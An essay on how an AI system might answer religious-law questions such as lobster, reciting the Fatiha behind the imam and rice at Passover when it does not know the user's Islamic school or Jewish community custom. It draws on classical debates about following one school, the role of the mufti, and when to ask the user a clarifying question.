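# How an AI system should answer "may I do X" when it does not know the person's religious school

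## What a person who asks "may I do X" needs to know

Islam and Judaism each have a large body of practical law on matters such as food, prayer, marriage and money, and believers within each religion follow different traditions of interpreting it. The traditions agree on many points, but on others one forbids what another allows or even requires. Believers have long taken their questions to a local scholar or a parent, and more recently to websites where scholars answer. Many now ask an AI system, often in a single line of text that gives no sign of which tradition they follow, though the right answer on a disputed point depends on it.

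A school (Arabic *madhhab*) is a tradition of Islamic legal interpretation. The four large Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and the main Shia school is the Ja'fari. A ruling is a school's established position on an act, for example that it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A fatwa is the answer a qualified scholar, called a mufti, gives to one person's question, fitted to that person's circumstances. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on Islamic rulings and leaves out fatwas because they vary with the context. One test item concerns the funeral prayer for a person whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe it, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do, and those positions stay the same whoever asks.

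Most believers are laypeople in the legal sense, who cannot derive rulings from the sources and must rely on someone who can. Following a scholar's or school's ruling without examining its proofs is called taqlid. In Shia practice, a layperson chooses a senior jurist, called a marja', and follows his rulings, so a Shia user may be asking about a particular living jurist's ruling as well as a school's.

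### Two questions that sound alike

Three people wrote to muftis with different questions about lobster. The first asked for the status of oyster, shrimp, lobster and shark in all four Sunni schools, and Desai's *Sea Food in the Four Madhahib* went through the schools in turn. The second was a Hanafi who often travelled in countries with a Shafi'i majority and asked about eating lobster there as the hosts do. MuftiSays' *Sea food* (2012) replied with the Hanafi ruling that only fish is lawful and lobster is not fish. The third asked whether shrimp and lobster are halal (lawful) and mentioned no school. Kutty's *Is Lobster Halal?* (2023) answered that Muslims may eat both. If the third person was a Hanafi, the answer contradicted their school, and the mufti could not have known this from the question.

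Desai's correspondent wanted information about the schools, while the traveller wanted to know what to do at the next dinner. Someone like the traveller must decide, often soon, whether to eat the dish, and needs an answer that their own tradition would accept. An accurate account of four schools can still leave them unsure what to do, particularly if they have never had to say which school they belong to.

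In *Follower Reciting Al-Fatiha in the Shafi’i School*, the Shafi'i scholar al-Akiti argues strongly for keeping comparison of the Islamic schools separate from deciding what to do. He regards the literature that compares the schools as a reference tool for specialists, and warns that laypeople who use it to decide what to do will be overwhelmed by conflicting opinions or drift towards whatever is easiest. Even scholars misread it. His article corrects a Hanafi writer who had consulted a comparative work and mistaken an early opinion of al-Shafi'i, the school's founder, for his final one. Al-Akiti advises people to take questions about their own lives to a representative of their own school, and to think hard before accepting the judgement of a scholar who cannot say which school he belongs to. That second piece of advice applies fairly well to a chatbot that answers without naming a school.

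Al-Akiti writes as a defender of the schools, and Muslims disagree about whether a layperson must keep to one of them. But his practical point also applies to people who feel free to choose among the schools, because they still need an answer they are willing to act on.

The wording of a question seldom reveals which kind it is. "Is lobster halal?" could come from a student writing an essay or from someone holding a menu. The best available count of how often people ask has the same ambiguity. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant, built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, that answers questions about Islam. They sampled 705 real queries from its chat interface, had three annotators label each one, and kept the majority label. Requests for a legal ruling were the largest group at 31.4%, or about 220 queries, followed by general questions about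 Islam at 29.1%. The annotators counted inheritance calculations (17.4%) and calculations of zakat, the obligatory alms (5.3%), separately, although the division of an estate can also depend on the school.

The ruling label includes both "Is X halal?" and "What is the ruling on music in Islam?", and it also covers points on which every school agrees. The share of people about to act on a disputed point must therefore be smaller than 31.4%. The sample comes from an assistant dedicated to Islam, so it doesn't show how common such questions are on general chatbots. Abbas and colleagues state that their system does not issue binding fatwas, but users still ask it fatwa-like questions, and a disclaimer does not stop them from acting on the reply.

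### May I eat lobster?

Sunni schools disagree about lobster because they interpret Qur'an 5:96, which permits the game of the sea, differently. *Is Lobster Permissible According to the Hanafi School?* (Rabbani, 2014) explains that Hanafi jurists limit the permission to what the Arabs customarily regarded as wholesome food from the sea, namely fish. The Arabs did not count lobster or crab as fish but do appear to have counted shrimp, so on Rabbani's account a Hanafi may eat shrimp but not lobster.

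The other three Sunni schools read the verse broadly. MUIS, Singapore's official Islamic council, cites it in *Are crabs that can live on the sea and land not permissible* for the Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali view that all marine animals are lawful. *Seafood in the four madhab*, a Hanafi answer from Darul Ifta Birmingham, reports the same division but adds that Malik excluded the eel.

Ja'fari law reaches the same result as Hanafi law, but for different reasons. According to Ijtihadnet's *Is Lobster, Clam, Oyster and Octopus Halal*, the leading Shia jurists rely on reports that forbid every sea creature without scales, and on another report that exempts shrimp. A follower of the marja' Ali al-Sistani can read in *Fish*, a question-and-answer page from the Office of Al-Sistani, that fish with scales and shrimp are lawful and lobster is forbidden.

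Two of the five schools forbid eating lobster and three allow it. None requires it, so a person who doesn't eat lobster breaks no school's rule.

### May I recite the Fatiha behind the imam?

The Fatiha, the short opening chapter of the Qur'an, is part of every cycle of the daily prayers. In a congregation, the imam recites it aloud in some prayers and inaudibly in others. The schools disagree about whether the people standing behind him should recite it too.

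Shafi'is hold that a person praying behind an imam must recite in every cycle, whether the imam recites aloud or silently. Al-Akiti takes this from the jurist al-Nawawi, who exempts only the latecomer, and adds that the imam should preferably pause after his own recitation to give the congregation time for theirs. Hanafis hold that the follower recites no Qur'an behind the imam in either kind of prayer, according to Hussain's *Follower Reciting Behind the Imam*. *Hanafi Silence Behind the Imam Explained* describes a Maliki position in between, in which the follower listens when the imam recites aloud and recites when he does not.

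Here abstaining no longer helps. Silence breaks the Shafi'i rule and recitation breaks the Hanafi one, so no act satisfies both.

The two possible mistakes are not equally serious, however. Shafi'is class the Fatiha as an integral of the prayer, and according to a Shafi'i manual from White Thread Press, a prayer with a missing integral is invalid and must be repeated. Hanafis class recitation behind the imam as prohibitively disliked, a grade just below outright prohibition, but it does not void the prayer, according to Rabbani in *Does reciting behind the imam invalidate prayer?*. Abdur Rahman, a Hanafi student of fatwa, told a worshipper who had recited behind an imam and was worried about having mispronounced a letter that followers should not recite at all, but that the prayer was valid. Under these rules reciting is the less serious mistake, though a Hanafi could repeat it at every congregational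 prayer.

### May I eat rice at Passover?

During the spring festival of Passover, Jews may not eat leavened food. Under Jewish law, only wheat, barley, spelt, oats and rye can become leaven. Rice is not among them, and *Rice on Pesach*, an explanation from the congregation Etz Ahaim, notes that the Talmud mentions a rice dish on the table on Passover night.

Sefaria's *Ashkenazim and Kitniyot* reproduces the text of the standard code of Jewish law, which records the split between communities. Joseph Karo, writing in Safed in the sixteenth century, permits cooked rice. Moses Isserles of Krakow added a gloss saying that the custom in Ashkenaz, the German lands, is to be strict, and that one should not change it. The custom covers a loose class of foods called *kitniyot*, which includes rice, corn, beans and lentils. Sefaria's *פניני הלכה בעיון*, a collection of sources on the subject, gives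 the reasons. People cook these foods like grain and mill them into similar flour, so people can confuse the two, and stray wheat kernels get into the sacks.

Both sides agree that rice is not leaven. They differ over whether a protective custom binds them, which depends mainly on descent. Peninei Halakha's *The Sephardic Custom* tells each person to continue the practice of their ancestors. An AI system would therefore need to know where the user's family comes from, and "Sephardi" may not be specific enough. Most Sephardi communities eat rice at Passover, but the Jews of Izmir and many Moroccan Jews do not. Marriage can also change the answer. According to the view in Sefaria's collection, an Ashkenazi woman who marries a Sephardi man takes on his custom and may eat rice. The Ashkenazi rule also has dissenters. Sefaria's *Eating Kitniyot on Pesach* includes a decision that permits these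 foods on the grounds that the old worries no longer apply and that the ban makes the festival more expensive.

Rabbis have dealt with people who do not know their own custom. Peanuts were a borderline case, avoided in Jerusalem and eaten in Lithuania, and the twentieth-century authority Moshe Feinstein allowed them to anyone unsure of their family's practice. For doubts about rice, Peninei Halakha recommends consulting a rabbi. As with lobster, a person who skips the rice satisfies both traditions. In both the peanut and rice cases, the believer lacks the information, whereas a chatbot's user can often supply it.

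### A question with one answer

An AI system can answer "May I eat salmon?" without knowing the person's school. Salmon is a fish with scales, so the Hanafi rule allows it. The other three Sunni schools allow all seafood, and al-Sistani's office allows salmon if it left the water alive or died in the net, which the office describes as the usual case. Similarly, ordinary bread at Passover is forbidden to both Ashkenazi and Sephardi Jews. Asking for the user's school before answering the salmon question would waste a turn, and listing all five schools would only repeat the same answer.

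| Question | No | Yes | Does one course satisfy all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I eat lobster? | Hanafi, Ja'fari | Maliki, Shafi'i, Hanbali | Yes: do not eat it |
| May I recite the Fatiha behind the imam? | Hanafi | Shafi'i (required) | No |
| May I eat rice at Passover? | Ashkenazi custom | Most Sephardi custom | Yes: do not eat it |
| May I eat salmon? | None | All five schools | Yes: eat it or leave it |

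A system therefore has to recognise that a question is disputed before it can choose how to answer it. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots are prone to fail here because their developers optimise them for a single fluent reply, which tends to present a real disagreement between jurists as a consensus. He infers this from how the systems work and gives no measurements. If he is right, some users who ask about lobster, which jurists dispute, get the kind of answer that is appropriate only for undisputed foods such as salmon.

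### Five ways to answer

Once a system has recognised the disagreement, it can respond in five ways. Applied to the lobster question, they come out roughly as follows.

- Ask: "Which school or scholar do you follow?"
- Survey: "The Hanafi and Ja'fari schools forbid lobster; the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow it."
- Answer from one school, often the region's: "Yes, you may," to a user in Malaysia, where the Shafi'i school predominates.
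- Give the cautious answer: "Leave it, since two schools forbid it and none requires you to eat it."
- Refer: "Please ask a scholar of your own school, or the office of your marja'."

The survey can also be written as a conditional answer: "If you are Hanafi or Ja'fari, no; if you are Maliki, Shafi'i or Hanbali, yes." This gives the same facts in a form that is easier to act on if the person knows their school.

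How useful each reply is depends on who is asking. For a Hanafi visitor to Malaysia who asks about lobster, the regional default is wrong and the cautious answer is right. A Shafi'i who follows the cautious answer gives up a meal that their school allows. Someone who doesn't know their school can do little with the clarifying question or the survey, but can still avoid the lobster. The Fatiha has no cautious answer, because reciting it breaks the Hanafi rule and staying silent breaks the Shafi'i one.

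## Must a layperson follow one school?

Muslim jurists have argued for roughly a thousand years about whether a layperson must follow a single school. If a layperson must, an answerer needs to know the user's school, but if a layperson may follow any qualified scholar they ask, the scholar can answer without knowing it.

Aslan (2023), in *‘Âmmînin Mezhebi Kendisine Danıştığı Müftînin Mezhebidir’ Kaidesi Bağlamında Günümüzde Âmmînin Taklid Meselesi*, reports three positions on taqlid from the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zarkashi. The leading jurists of the four Sunni schools agree that taqlid is required of laypeople and forbidden to a mujtahid, a jurist who can derive rulings from the sources himself. Ibn Hazm and some Mu'tazili theologians forbade taqlid to everyone and expected each believer to work out rulings as far as their own learning allowed. Some literalists made it a duty for everyone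 and forbade independent reasoning.

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) defended that last position by pointing out that the Companions, the Prophet's followers, answered people's questions without telling them to become scholars. He added that if everyone trained as a jurist, crops would wither and trades would stop.

On nearly every view, a person who asks about lobster should therefore rely on someone else's ruling. Scholars disagree about whether the person must follow the same authority every time.

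### One school for everything

The Deobandi movement of Hanafi seminaries, which began in northern India, generally holds that a layperson must follow one school in all its rulings. Rahman (2014), in *The Obligation of Adhering to a Single Madhhab in All Its Rulings*, defends this view by quoting jurists of all four Sunni schools.

Rahman's main argument is that laypeople cannot weigh the proofs behind two rulings on lobster, so if they may choose between the rulings, only preference can decide, even if they sincerely believe otherwise. He concludes that religious obligation would then lose its meaning, because a person could drop any duty that some school did not impose. The eleventh-century Shafi'i jurist al-Juwayni made the same point more formally. If one school forbids an act, another permits it, and a layperson may follow either as he likes, then the act is neither forbidden nor permitted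 for him.

Rahman accepts that the first generations of Muslims asked whichever scholar they could reach. He thinks this was safe because they usually heard only one opinion and could not know it in advance. By about the tenth century the schools had written down rulings on almost everything, and a person could find out which school was the most lenient before asking anyone. On that reasoning, an AI system that lists every school's ruling in seconds makes restricting laypeople to one school more necessary than it was in al-Juwayni's time.

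The only judgement left to the layperson is which school is soundest overall. Al-Ghazali compares this to finding the best doctor in town without knowing medicine, which people do by going on what they hear and where others go. After choosing an imam (here the founder of a school), the layperson may not decide that the imam was wrong on one point, since that would amount to claiming knowledge the imam lacked.

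Some Hanafi jurists applied this strictly. For example, a man declares, "Every woman I marry is divorced," and later marries. The divorce takes effect under Hanafi law but not under Shafi'i law. Rahman quotes the twelfth-century jurist al-Marghinani, who held that if this man is a Hanafi and a Shafi'i mufti tells him that his marriage stands, the fatwa is no proof for him. A few early Hanafis did let him accept it. Rahman explains this away by noting that one of the school's own early authorities reportedly held the same opinion as the mufti. If al-Marghinani is right, a person may not act on an answer from another school, even if it reports that school accurately.

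### How mixing schools can invalidate an act

Rahman's other main argument is that the rulings of a school depend on one another. Each school builds on its own principles, so a person who moves between schools may rely on a principle in one matter and on its opposite in the next. The result can be worse with talfiq, which means combining rulings from several schools in a single act in a way that no school accepts as a whole.

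The Maliki jurist al-Maziri (d. 1141) gave an example that jurists still use. A man wants to marry without the bride's guardian, citing Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school; without witnesses, citing Malik; and for a trivial dower (the payment a husband owes his wife), citing al-Shafi'i.

| Requirement | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | This marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bride's guardian | Not required for an adult woman | Required | Required | Absent |
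| Witnesses at the contract | Required | Not required | Required | Absent |
| Minimum dower | Yes | Yes | No | Trivial sum |

For each omission, the man can cite a school that permits it, and each answer he relied on was correct on its own. But a Hanafi judge would reject the marriage because it had no witnesses, a Maliki judge because it had no guardian, and a Shafi'i judge because it had neither.

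People can also do this by accident. A Hanafi man must wash again before praying if he bleeds but not if he touches his wife's skin, and the Shafi'i rule is the reverse. A man who has done both might ask about each separately, be told twice that he need not wash, and then pray in a state that neither school accepts. A chatbot that answers each question from whichever school its sources favour could easily cause this, and the user would have no way of noticing.

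The argument from talfiq shows that a person should not mix rulings from different schools within one act, but it is weaker support for staying in one school for life. Many jurists who allow movement between schools also forbid such mixing. Eating lobster as a Shafi'i on Monday does not affect the validity of a prayer performed as a Hanafi on Tuesday. Rahman defends the one-school rule by arguing that laypeople cannot in practice be trusted to keep their acts separate. He recommends the rule partly as a precaution, because moving between schools often leads to something forbidden.

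### How settled is the one-school rule?

Rahman also claims a consensus, citing al-Ghazali and the Maliki judge 'Iyad (d. 1149). This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because he himself quotes a report from Ibn Barhan, a companion of al-Ghazali, that Shafi'i jurists held two views on whether a layperson must adopt a school at all. Rahman also names several eminent jurists who did not require it, including al-Nawawi and Ibn Taymiyya, but sets them aside because they wrote after the consensus had formed. Aslan, by contrast, reports that most jurists hold that following a particular school is not obligatory.

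Sources disagree even about the Hanafi school's position. Rahman presents the one-school rule as its official doctrine. An unsigned blog post, *Legality Of The Four Schools Of Sunni Islamic Thought* (2014), calls the contrary view the established Hanafi opinion and cites the nineteenth-century jurist Ibn 'Abidin for it, although Aslan lists Ibn 'Abidin among those who require a school. The post is weak evidence about Ibn 'Abidin, but it does show that two people can both call themselves Hanafi and disagree about whether they must follow the school's ruling against eating lobster.

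The stricter authorities also rejected the usual reasons for belonging to a school. The Shafi'i jurist al-Harrasi, a student of al-Juwayni, forbade people to follow a school merely because their forefathers had done so, and 'Iyad said the same of family and neighbours. Both wanted the layperson to try to identify the most learned imam. Al-Ghazali was less strict and allowed people to rely on their parents' praise of Malik or al-Shafi'i if they found it convincing. In Jewish practice, by contrast, a person follows their ancestors' custom on eating rice at Passover because it is their ancestors' custom.

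Rahman allows two exceptions. The ruling may change where one school's position causes extreme difficulty. A person who hasn't yet chosen a school, or who cannot fully access any one school's rulings, may take a fatwa from a scholar of any school. The second exception would cover a fair number of the people who write to a chatbot, such as recent converts.

### Taking the easiest ruling

Much of the case for following one school rests on the fear that people will otherwise pick the easiest ruling on each question, for example by following the Shafi'is on eating lobster and another school on something else. Ibn al-Humam, a fifteenth-century Hanafi, thought this fear was probably why earlier jurists had required laypeople to follow one school. He did not share it and, Rahman reports, allowed people to seek out the easiest opinions. Rahman objects that Ibn 'Abd al-Barr had already recorded a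 consensus against the practice in the eleventh century.

The thirteenth-century Shafi'i 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam is a more doubtful case. Rahman quotes a later Maliki, al-Wansharisi, who attributes a similar permission to him and rejects it as a novelty. But according to Aslan, 'Izz al-Din allowed a layperson to follow another school only if this did not lead to chasing concessions or making light of religion, and did not overturn a judgment already given. Aslan's version is closer to the mainstream. Critics may have presented a conditional permission as unconditional.

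Other jurists drew the line in different places. Aslan collects several of their tests:

- Hardship: a person in real difficulty may use another school's ruling, provided the aim is not to escape a duty altogether.
- Evidence: the Hanafi jurist al-Quduri allowed a person to follow another school where they saw that its proof was stronger.
- Timing: al-Amidi and others held that someone who has already acted on one imam's ruling may not adopt another's on the same matter.
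- Direction: some jurists forbade a switch that turns an obligation into an option. A Hanafi, for whom the late-night witr prayer is compulsory, may not become a Shafi'i for the evening in order to skip it.

The question "May I eat lobster?" does not contain enough information to apply any of these tests. Two of them depend on the person's motive or circumstances, and the timing test depends on whether the person has already eaten it. A mufti can find these things out in conversation.

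The ban on picking the easiest rulings also leaves room for a mufti to help a questioner out of a difficulty. In a chapter translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019), the thirteenth-century Shafi'i scholar al-Nawawi passes on the advice that a mufti who sees a harmless way out for the questioner should point it out. A man once told Abu Hanifa that he had sworn to have intercourse with his wife by day in Ramadan, without sinning or incurring the penalty for breaking the fast. Abu Hanifa told him to take her on a journey, because travellers are exempt from fasting.

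Whole schools have also borrowed rulings. According to IlmGate, Hanafi scholars adopted the Shafi'i permission to take a salary for teaching the Qur'an and the Maliki rule on a missing man's wife. In those cases jurists decided that the need was general and changed the ruling for everyone, so no individual was choosing whatever suited them. Rahman and Ibn al-Humam could both accept that, but they disagree about whether laypeople may do something similar for themselves.

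### The school of the person's mufti

The main rival to the one-school view is the maxim that the layperson has no school, and his school is that of his mufti. As Aslan describes the reasoning, a school is a method of interpretation, and choosing one means knowing how it works, comparing it with others and preferring it for a reason. A layperson has done none of this. On one version of the view, a person who has never read a single book of a school's law does not become a Hanafi or a Shafi'i by claiming to be one. Such a person can ask a qualified scholar and act on the answer.

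Supporters of the maxim point out that people took their questions to whichever Companion they liked, and none of the Companions objected. They also tell a story in which the caliph al-Mansur offered to impose Malik's law book on the whole empire. Malik refused because the Companions had scattered to different regions and taught different reports there, and people were already acting on them. Supporters argue that if the founder of a school would not have everyone bound to his rulings, later Malikis and Hanafis can hardly insist that everyone follow their own school's.

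Rahman answers that the maxim belongs to the time before the schools had complete written codes, and he quotes the sixteenth-century Shafi'i Ibn Hajar al-Haytami in support. The dates do not fit this well. By Aslan's account, al-Nawawi preferred the view that a layperson may follow any mujtahid, and he wrote about three centuries after the codes were in place. The maxim is also still in use. Islamweb's *Following a madhhab*, a fatwa for a reader who asked whether Muslims may follow any school in worship, tells ordinary people to ask a reliable scholar and follow his answer, and adds that no particular school is compulsory. The Egyptian-born scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi held a similar view and said that a layperson could put different questions to different scholars.

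The layperson's freedom has limits. Al-Nawawi requires the questioner to look for someone known to be qualified to give fatwas. A teaching post or an association with scholarship is not enough, and a person who finds nobody qualified nearby must travel. The Saudi scholar Ibn 'Uthaymin, who also accepted the maxim, used it against a hypothetical smoker who claimed the right to follow scholars abroad who allow tobacco. He argued that the smoker, as a layperson, must follow the trusted scholars of his own country. In practice, this is close to the one-school rule, except that the layperson follows local scholars instead of a school.

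If the maxim is right, Kutty made no mistake when he allowed lobster to a person who had named no school, even if that person came from a Hanafi family, because the person's school for that question was Kutty's.

### Following the evidence

Other Muslims object to laypeople following a school at all and want them to follow the Qur'an and the Prophet's example (the Sunna) wherever these are clear. Hamdeh (2021), in *When God speaks, who gets to say what He means?*, describes a roughly two-century dispute between Traditionalists, who insist on the methods of the four schools, and Salafis, who criticise those methods. He counts it among the most contentious debates in modern Islam.

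Critics of taqlid usually cite the fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist Ibn al-Qayyim, who argued against it at length. He and others could quote the founders of the schools. Abu Hanifa forbade people to give fatwas based on his opinion unless they knew his proof for it. Al-Shafi'i told people not to imitate him where he contradicted a sound report of the Prophet. In a saying that Ibn al-Qayyim transmits, he also compared a person who seeks knowledge without proof to someone gathering firewood in the dark. Critics also cite Qur'an 9:31, which blames earlier communities for taking their rabbis and monks as lords. The Prophet explained that these communities had accepted as forbidden whatever those men forbade. Aslan, who reports these texts, thinks the founders were condemning thoughtless imitation and did not mean to stop a layperson from relying on a mufti.

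al-Kiranawi (2011), in *Al-Din al-Qayyim*, replies to Ibn al-Qayyim in a treatise that he drafted in India in the 1930s as part of a defence of the Hanafi school. He attributes to Ibn al-Qayyim the view that when mujtahids disagree, everyone must let the Qur'an and Sunna judge between them. His central objection is that a person who has to ask the scholars is, for the same reason, unable to decide which of them is right. He makes his case largely from Ibn al-Qayyim's own book. It includes a report that someone asked Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, how many reports of the Prophet a man must memorise to become a jurist. Ahmad said no to one hundred thousand, to two hundred thousand and to three hundred thousand, and at four hundred thousand he only moved his hand in a gesture. If the standard for giving fatwas is that high, al-Kiranawi asks in effect, how can ordinary people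 overrule those who meet it?

He adds that the critics practise taqlid without admitting it. They say that Abu Hanifa contradicted a sound report, but when asked how they know it is sound, they name a later scholar who graded it, such as Ibn Hajar al-'Asqalani, and so rely on one authority instead of another. This is a good point, and it applies especially to AI systems. When a chatbot shows a user the "evidence" on lobster, the user relies on the chatbot to choose the texts, translate them, grade the reports and very often draw the conclusion.

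The reply works best against a layperson who reads alone. It works less well against a more modest proposal by al-Qaradawi, which Aslan also reports. Al-Qaradawi proposes that if a trusted scholar tells a layperson that their school's proof on some point is weak, the layperson should take the stronger view. The scholar weighs the proofs and the layperson judges only the scholar, and al-Ghazali already lets laypeople judge between imams as they would between doctors. The two camps are therefore closer than their polemics suggest. They differ over whether a layperson's trust in a scholar must cover every issue or can change from one issue to the next.

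### A living authority

Twelver Shia (Ja'fari) law comes close to the one-school view by tying the layperson to a chosen marja'. The manuals of rulings that marja's publish for their followers usually begin by requiring that a marja' be an adult man of sound mind, a Twelver Shia of legitimate birth, and upright in conduct. Someone choosing for the first time must normally choose a living marja', but a person already following one may in many cases continue after his death. Sunni practice differs on this point. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* states that a person may imitate the dead, and the founders of the four Sunni schools all died more than eleven centuries ago.

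Where leading jurists differ, a layperson should generally follow the most learned of them. Laypeople are not expected to test the jurists' knowledge of law themselves. They may rely on the testimony of people able to judge it, typically two upright experts, or on a jurist's reputation if it leaves them confident. This rule is a more systematic version of al-Ghazali's advice about doctors.

Someone who has never chosen a marja' is still bound by the law and should choose one, or act with precaution until they do. What they did before choosing still counts if it matches the rulings of the marja' they should have been following. A Shia user who has eaten shrimp for years without following a marja' would have little to worry about, since the leading jurists allow it.

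### What the answerer has to find out

If a layperson must follow one school, the answerer must ask which school the user follows. Even a guess that is likely to be right is risky, because an answer from another school does not count as proof for the user. If the user has no school, Rahman's exception allows them to take a fatwa from a scholar of any school, at least until they choose a school.

For a Shia user, knowing that the school is Ja'fari is often enough to answer a question about lobster, on which the leading jurists agree. Where they disagree, the AI system also needs the name of the user's marja'. A user who has no marja' needs help choosing one before getting an answer on the particular point.

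Under the maxim, a qualified mufti can answer from his own school without asking about the person's, though he may still need to ask about their circumstances. Those who put the evidence first hold that the person's school should not change the answer, and that the answerer must give the proof in a form the person can follow. Even al-Nawawi, who belonged firmly to a school, saw no harm in a mufti citing a short, clear proof, though others before him had wanted to keep proofs for jurists.

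Users rarely tell an AI system which of these views they hold, and a Deobandi Hanafi and a reader of Islamweb can type the same words. If the system answers without asking about the user's school, it in effect applies the maxim, perhaps without its developers having considered the matter. Asking does not commit it in the same way. A user who accepts the maxim can reply "none" and lose a few seconds, whereas a user who believes in keeping to one school may receive a ruling they cannot use if the system does not ask.

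### Can a machine take the mufti's place?

The maxim that a layperson's school is that of whoever answers him concerns muftis, so it does not allow a chatbot to answer from any school. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* requires a mufti to be a legally responsible Muslim, trustworthy, of sound mind and upright conduct, and a jurist by training and temperament. He may be blind, or mute if he can write, so answering only in text would not disqualify a chatbot. But a mufti reports to people on behalf of the revealed law, and he answers to God for what he reports. Malik would not give fatwas until seventy people had testified that he was qualified. A language model does not carry this responsibility, even if it scores well on a test of Islamic law.

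Al-Nawawi discusses a person who is not a mufti and has memorised only a book or two of a school's law. A layperson who finds nobody better nearby must first try to reach a mufti elsewhere. If that is impossible, they may ask this person, who can pass on the ruling as written, provided that the same case appears in a trustworthy book. The layperson is then following the imam of the school, and the person they asked only relays the ruling.

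This role suits a machine much better than the mufti's does, though not perfectly. Al-Nawawi was thinking of a human messenger whose reports people had reason to trust, and a language model can misquote a book even when given the text. His first condition is also hard to meet today, because most people who can reach a chatbot can also write to a mufti. A defender of chatbots might answer that looking up a ruling is not giving a fatwa, and that nobody needs to travel to find a mufti before opening a book. That seems right, as long as the user understands that the chatbot is reporting what the book says, not judging their own case.

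A messenger also has to be carrying somebody's ruling, and the maxim fails for a general chatbot on this point. When a layperson asks a Hanafi mufti, the mufti's training determines which school the answer comes from. A general chatbot was trained on the books of all five schools and belongs to none of them, so saying that the user's school is the chatbot's school doesn't identify a school. The choice then depends on something else, such as the balance of the training data or an instruction from the developer, and no jurist quoted here treats either as a reason to follow one school over another.

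A narrower system could do better. For example, a Hanafi institute could build an assistant that retrieves only from its own muftis' published fatwas and names the mufti each time. Someone who knows this and chooses to use it would be doing something close to what al-Qaradawi and Islamweb recommend, because they have picked scholars they trust and the assistant delivers those scholars' answers. If a mufti reads each reply before it goes out, the person is consulting a mufti who uses software.

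Al-Nawawi's messenger also may not reason from a similar case when the exact one is not in the book, even if he is convinced that there is no difference between them. If a Hanafi manual forbids lobster but doesn't mention lobster-flavoured crisps, he has to send the person to a mufti. A language model will usually extend the ruling to the crisps, and unless its developers have made it mark such extensions, the user cannot tell which part of the answer came from the manual.

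## Asking which school or authority the person follows

Classical manuals for muftis tell them to ask when a question leaves out something the answer depends on. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, which draws heavily on an earlier manual by Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), says it is a mistake to give a single answer to a question that covers several cases. If the questioner is present, the manual says the best and safest course is to ask for the missing detail. If the mufti cannot find the questioner, he must give a separate ruling for each case. If he does not understand a written question at all, he may reply that he needs more explanation. One jurist used to write back asking the questioner to come and speak to him.

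A person typing to a chatbot counts as present because they can reply within seconds. By the manual's standard, the system should ask them, and give a list of cases only to someone who has gone away.

The Maliki jurist Abu al-Hasan and others disliked listing the cases because, they said, it teaches immoral people, presumably by showing them which facts to claim. The lobster question carries the same risk, because a system that lists the five schools' rulings before asking for the user's school tells the user which schools to name to get a yes. If it asks first, the user names a school before learning its ruling. This is a weak safeguard, since some users already know the rulings and anyone can ask again and name another school. Still, people who fear that laypeople will pick the easiest rulings have a reason to prefer that the system ask for the user's school rather than list every school's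 ruling.

Under the manual, muftis do not have to check everything. In an inheritance case, the mufti need not mention that an heir must not have killed the deceased, because people already understand that. If the case involves brothers, however, he must specify whether they share both parents with the deceased or only one, because their shares differ. A detail is therefore worth raising if it could easily go either way and would change the answer. The person's school is worth raising for a question about lobster, because the person could easily follow a school that permits it or one that does not, but not for a question about salmon, because the school would not change the answer.

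### Whose school does the answer come from?

The missing details in these passages are facts about the case. Under the manual, the mufti should state his own school by writing "al-Shafi'i" or "al-Hanafi" after his name at the end of the fatwa, so that the reader can see where the answer comes from. The manual has no instruction to ask which school the questioner follows.

Some fatwa websites do much the same. IslamQA.org files *Adhering to one Madhab* under Hanafi law and prints "Answered as per Hanafi Fiqh" (*fiqh* means Islamic law) above the reply, which comes from another site, Askimam.org. The questioner also gives his school and asks whether a Hanafi may follow the Shafi'i school in trimming his beard to less than a fist's length. The answer is no, because he must keep to one school in everything. If he had asked about the beard without giving his school, he could still have seen from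 the label which school's ruling he was reading.

A general chatbot's reply often has no label naming a school, and a one-line question doesn't name one either. AMJA's *Recommendations of the Conference on Principles of Giving Religious Rulings (Fatwaa)*, from an assembly of Muslim jurists in America, makes the questioner partly responsible for not writing so briefly that important points are missing. But a person who doesn't know that the schools disagree about lobster has no reason to mention theirs. The system is more likely to know about the disagreement, so it is better placed to raise it.

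### Al-Qarafi's stranger

The best-known advice on asking first comes from the thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi. In the translation given in *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, he says that a mufti answering a person from another region should ask about the customs there and base the fatwa on them rather than on the customs of his own land, even where the mufti's books record something else. Ibn al-Qayyim quoted this with approval and added that a mufti who answers everyone from the books, whatever their customs and circumstances, does more harm than a doctor who treats every patient from the same medical book.

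Al-Qarafi was writing about custom, which matters most when a ruling depends on what people mean by their words. If a man swears to eat no meat, for example, local usage can decide whether eating fish breaks the oath. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* forbids a mufti to rule on oaths unless he comes from the speaker's locality or knows its usage as well as the locals do. When a reader asked the Hanafi mufti Ebrahim Desai whether to prefer a local mufti to him, Desai replied that the local mufti's fatwa takes preference if the ruling rests on local custom.

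Al-Qarafi's reasoning also supports asking about schools, at least for people who hold that a layperson must follow one school. His advice does not directly require it, because a school's ruling on lobster does not change with local custom in this way. But a mufti should not assume that a stranger lives by the rules he takes for granted, and he can find out by asking one question. This advice matters more for a chatbot than for a town mufti, because nearly all its users are strangers and it cannot see their dress or hear their accent.

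A rabbi who is asked about rice at Passover also has to ask about the family's community and sometimes about a husband's custom. Most people can say what their parents ate at Passover more easily than which legal authority they follow.

### When asking is worth a turn

Asking has a cost, so a system needs a rule for when to do it. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm L. Let p be the chance that the best ruling the system could give immediately is right for this person. If it answers at once, the expected value is

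p − (1 − p)L.

Now suppose that it asks. With probability k the person can name a school and gets the right ruling, worth 1. Otherwise the system falls back on the ruling it would have given anyway. Either way, the extra turn costs c, so the expected value of asking is

k + (1 − k)[p − (1 − p)L] − c.

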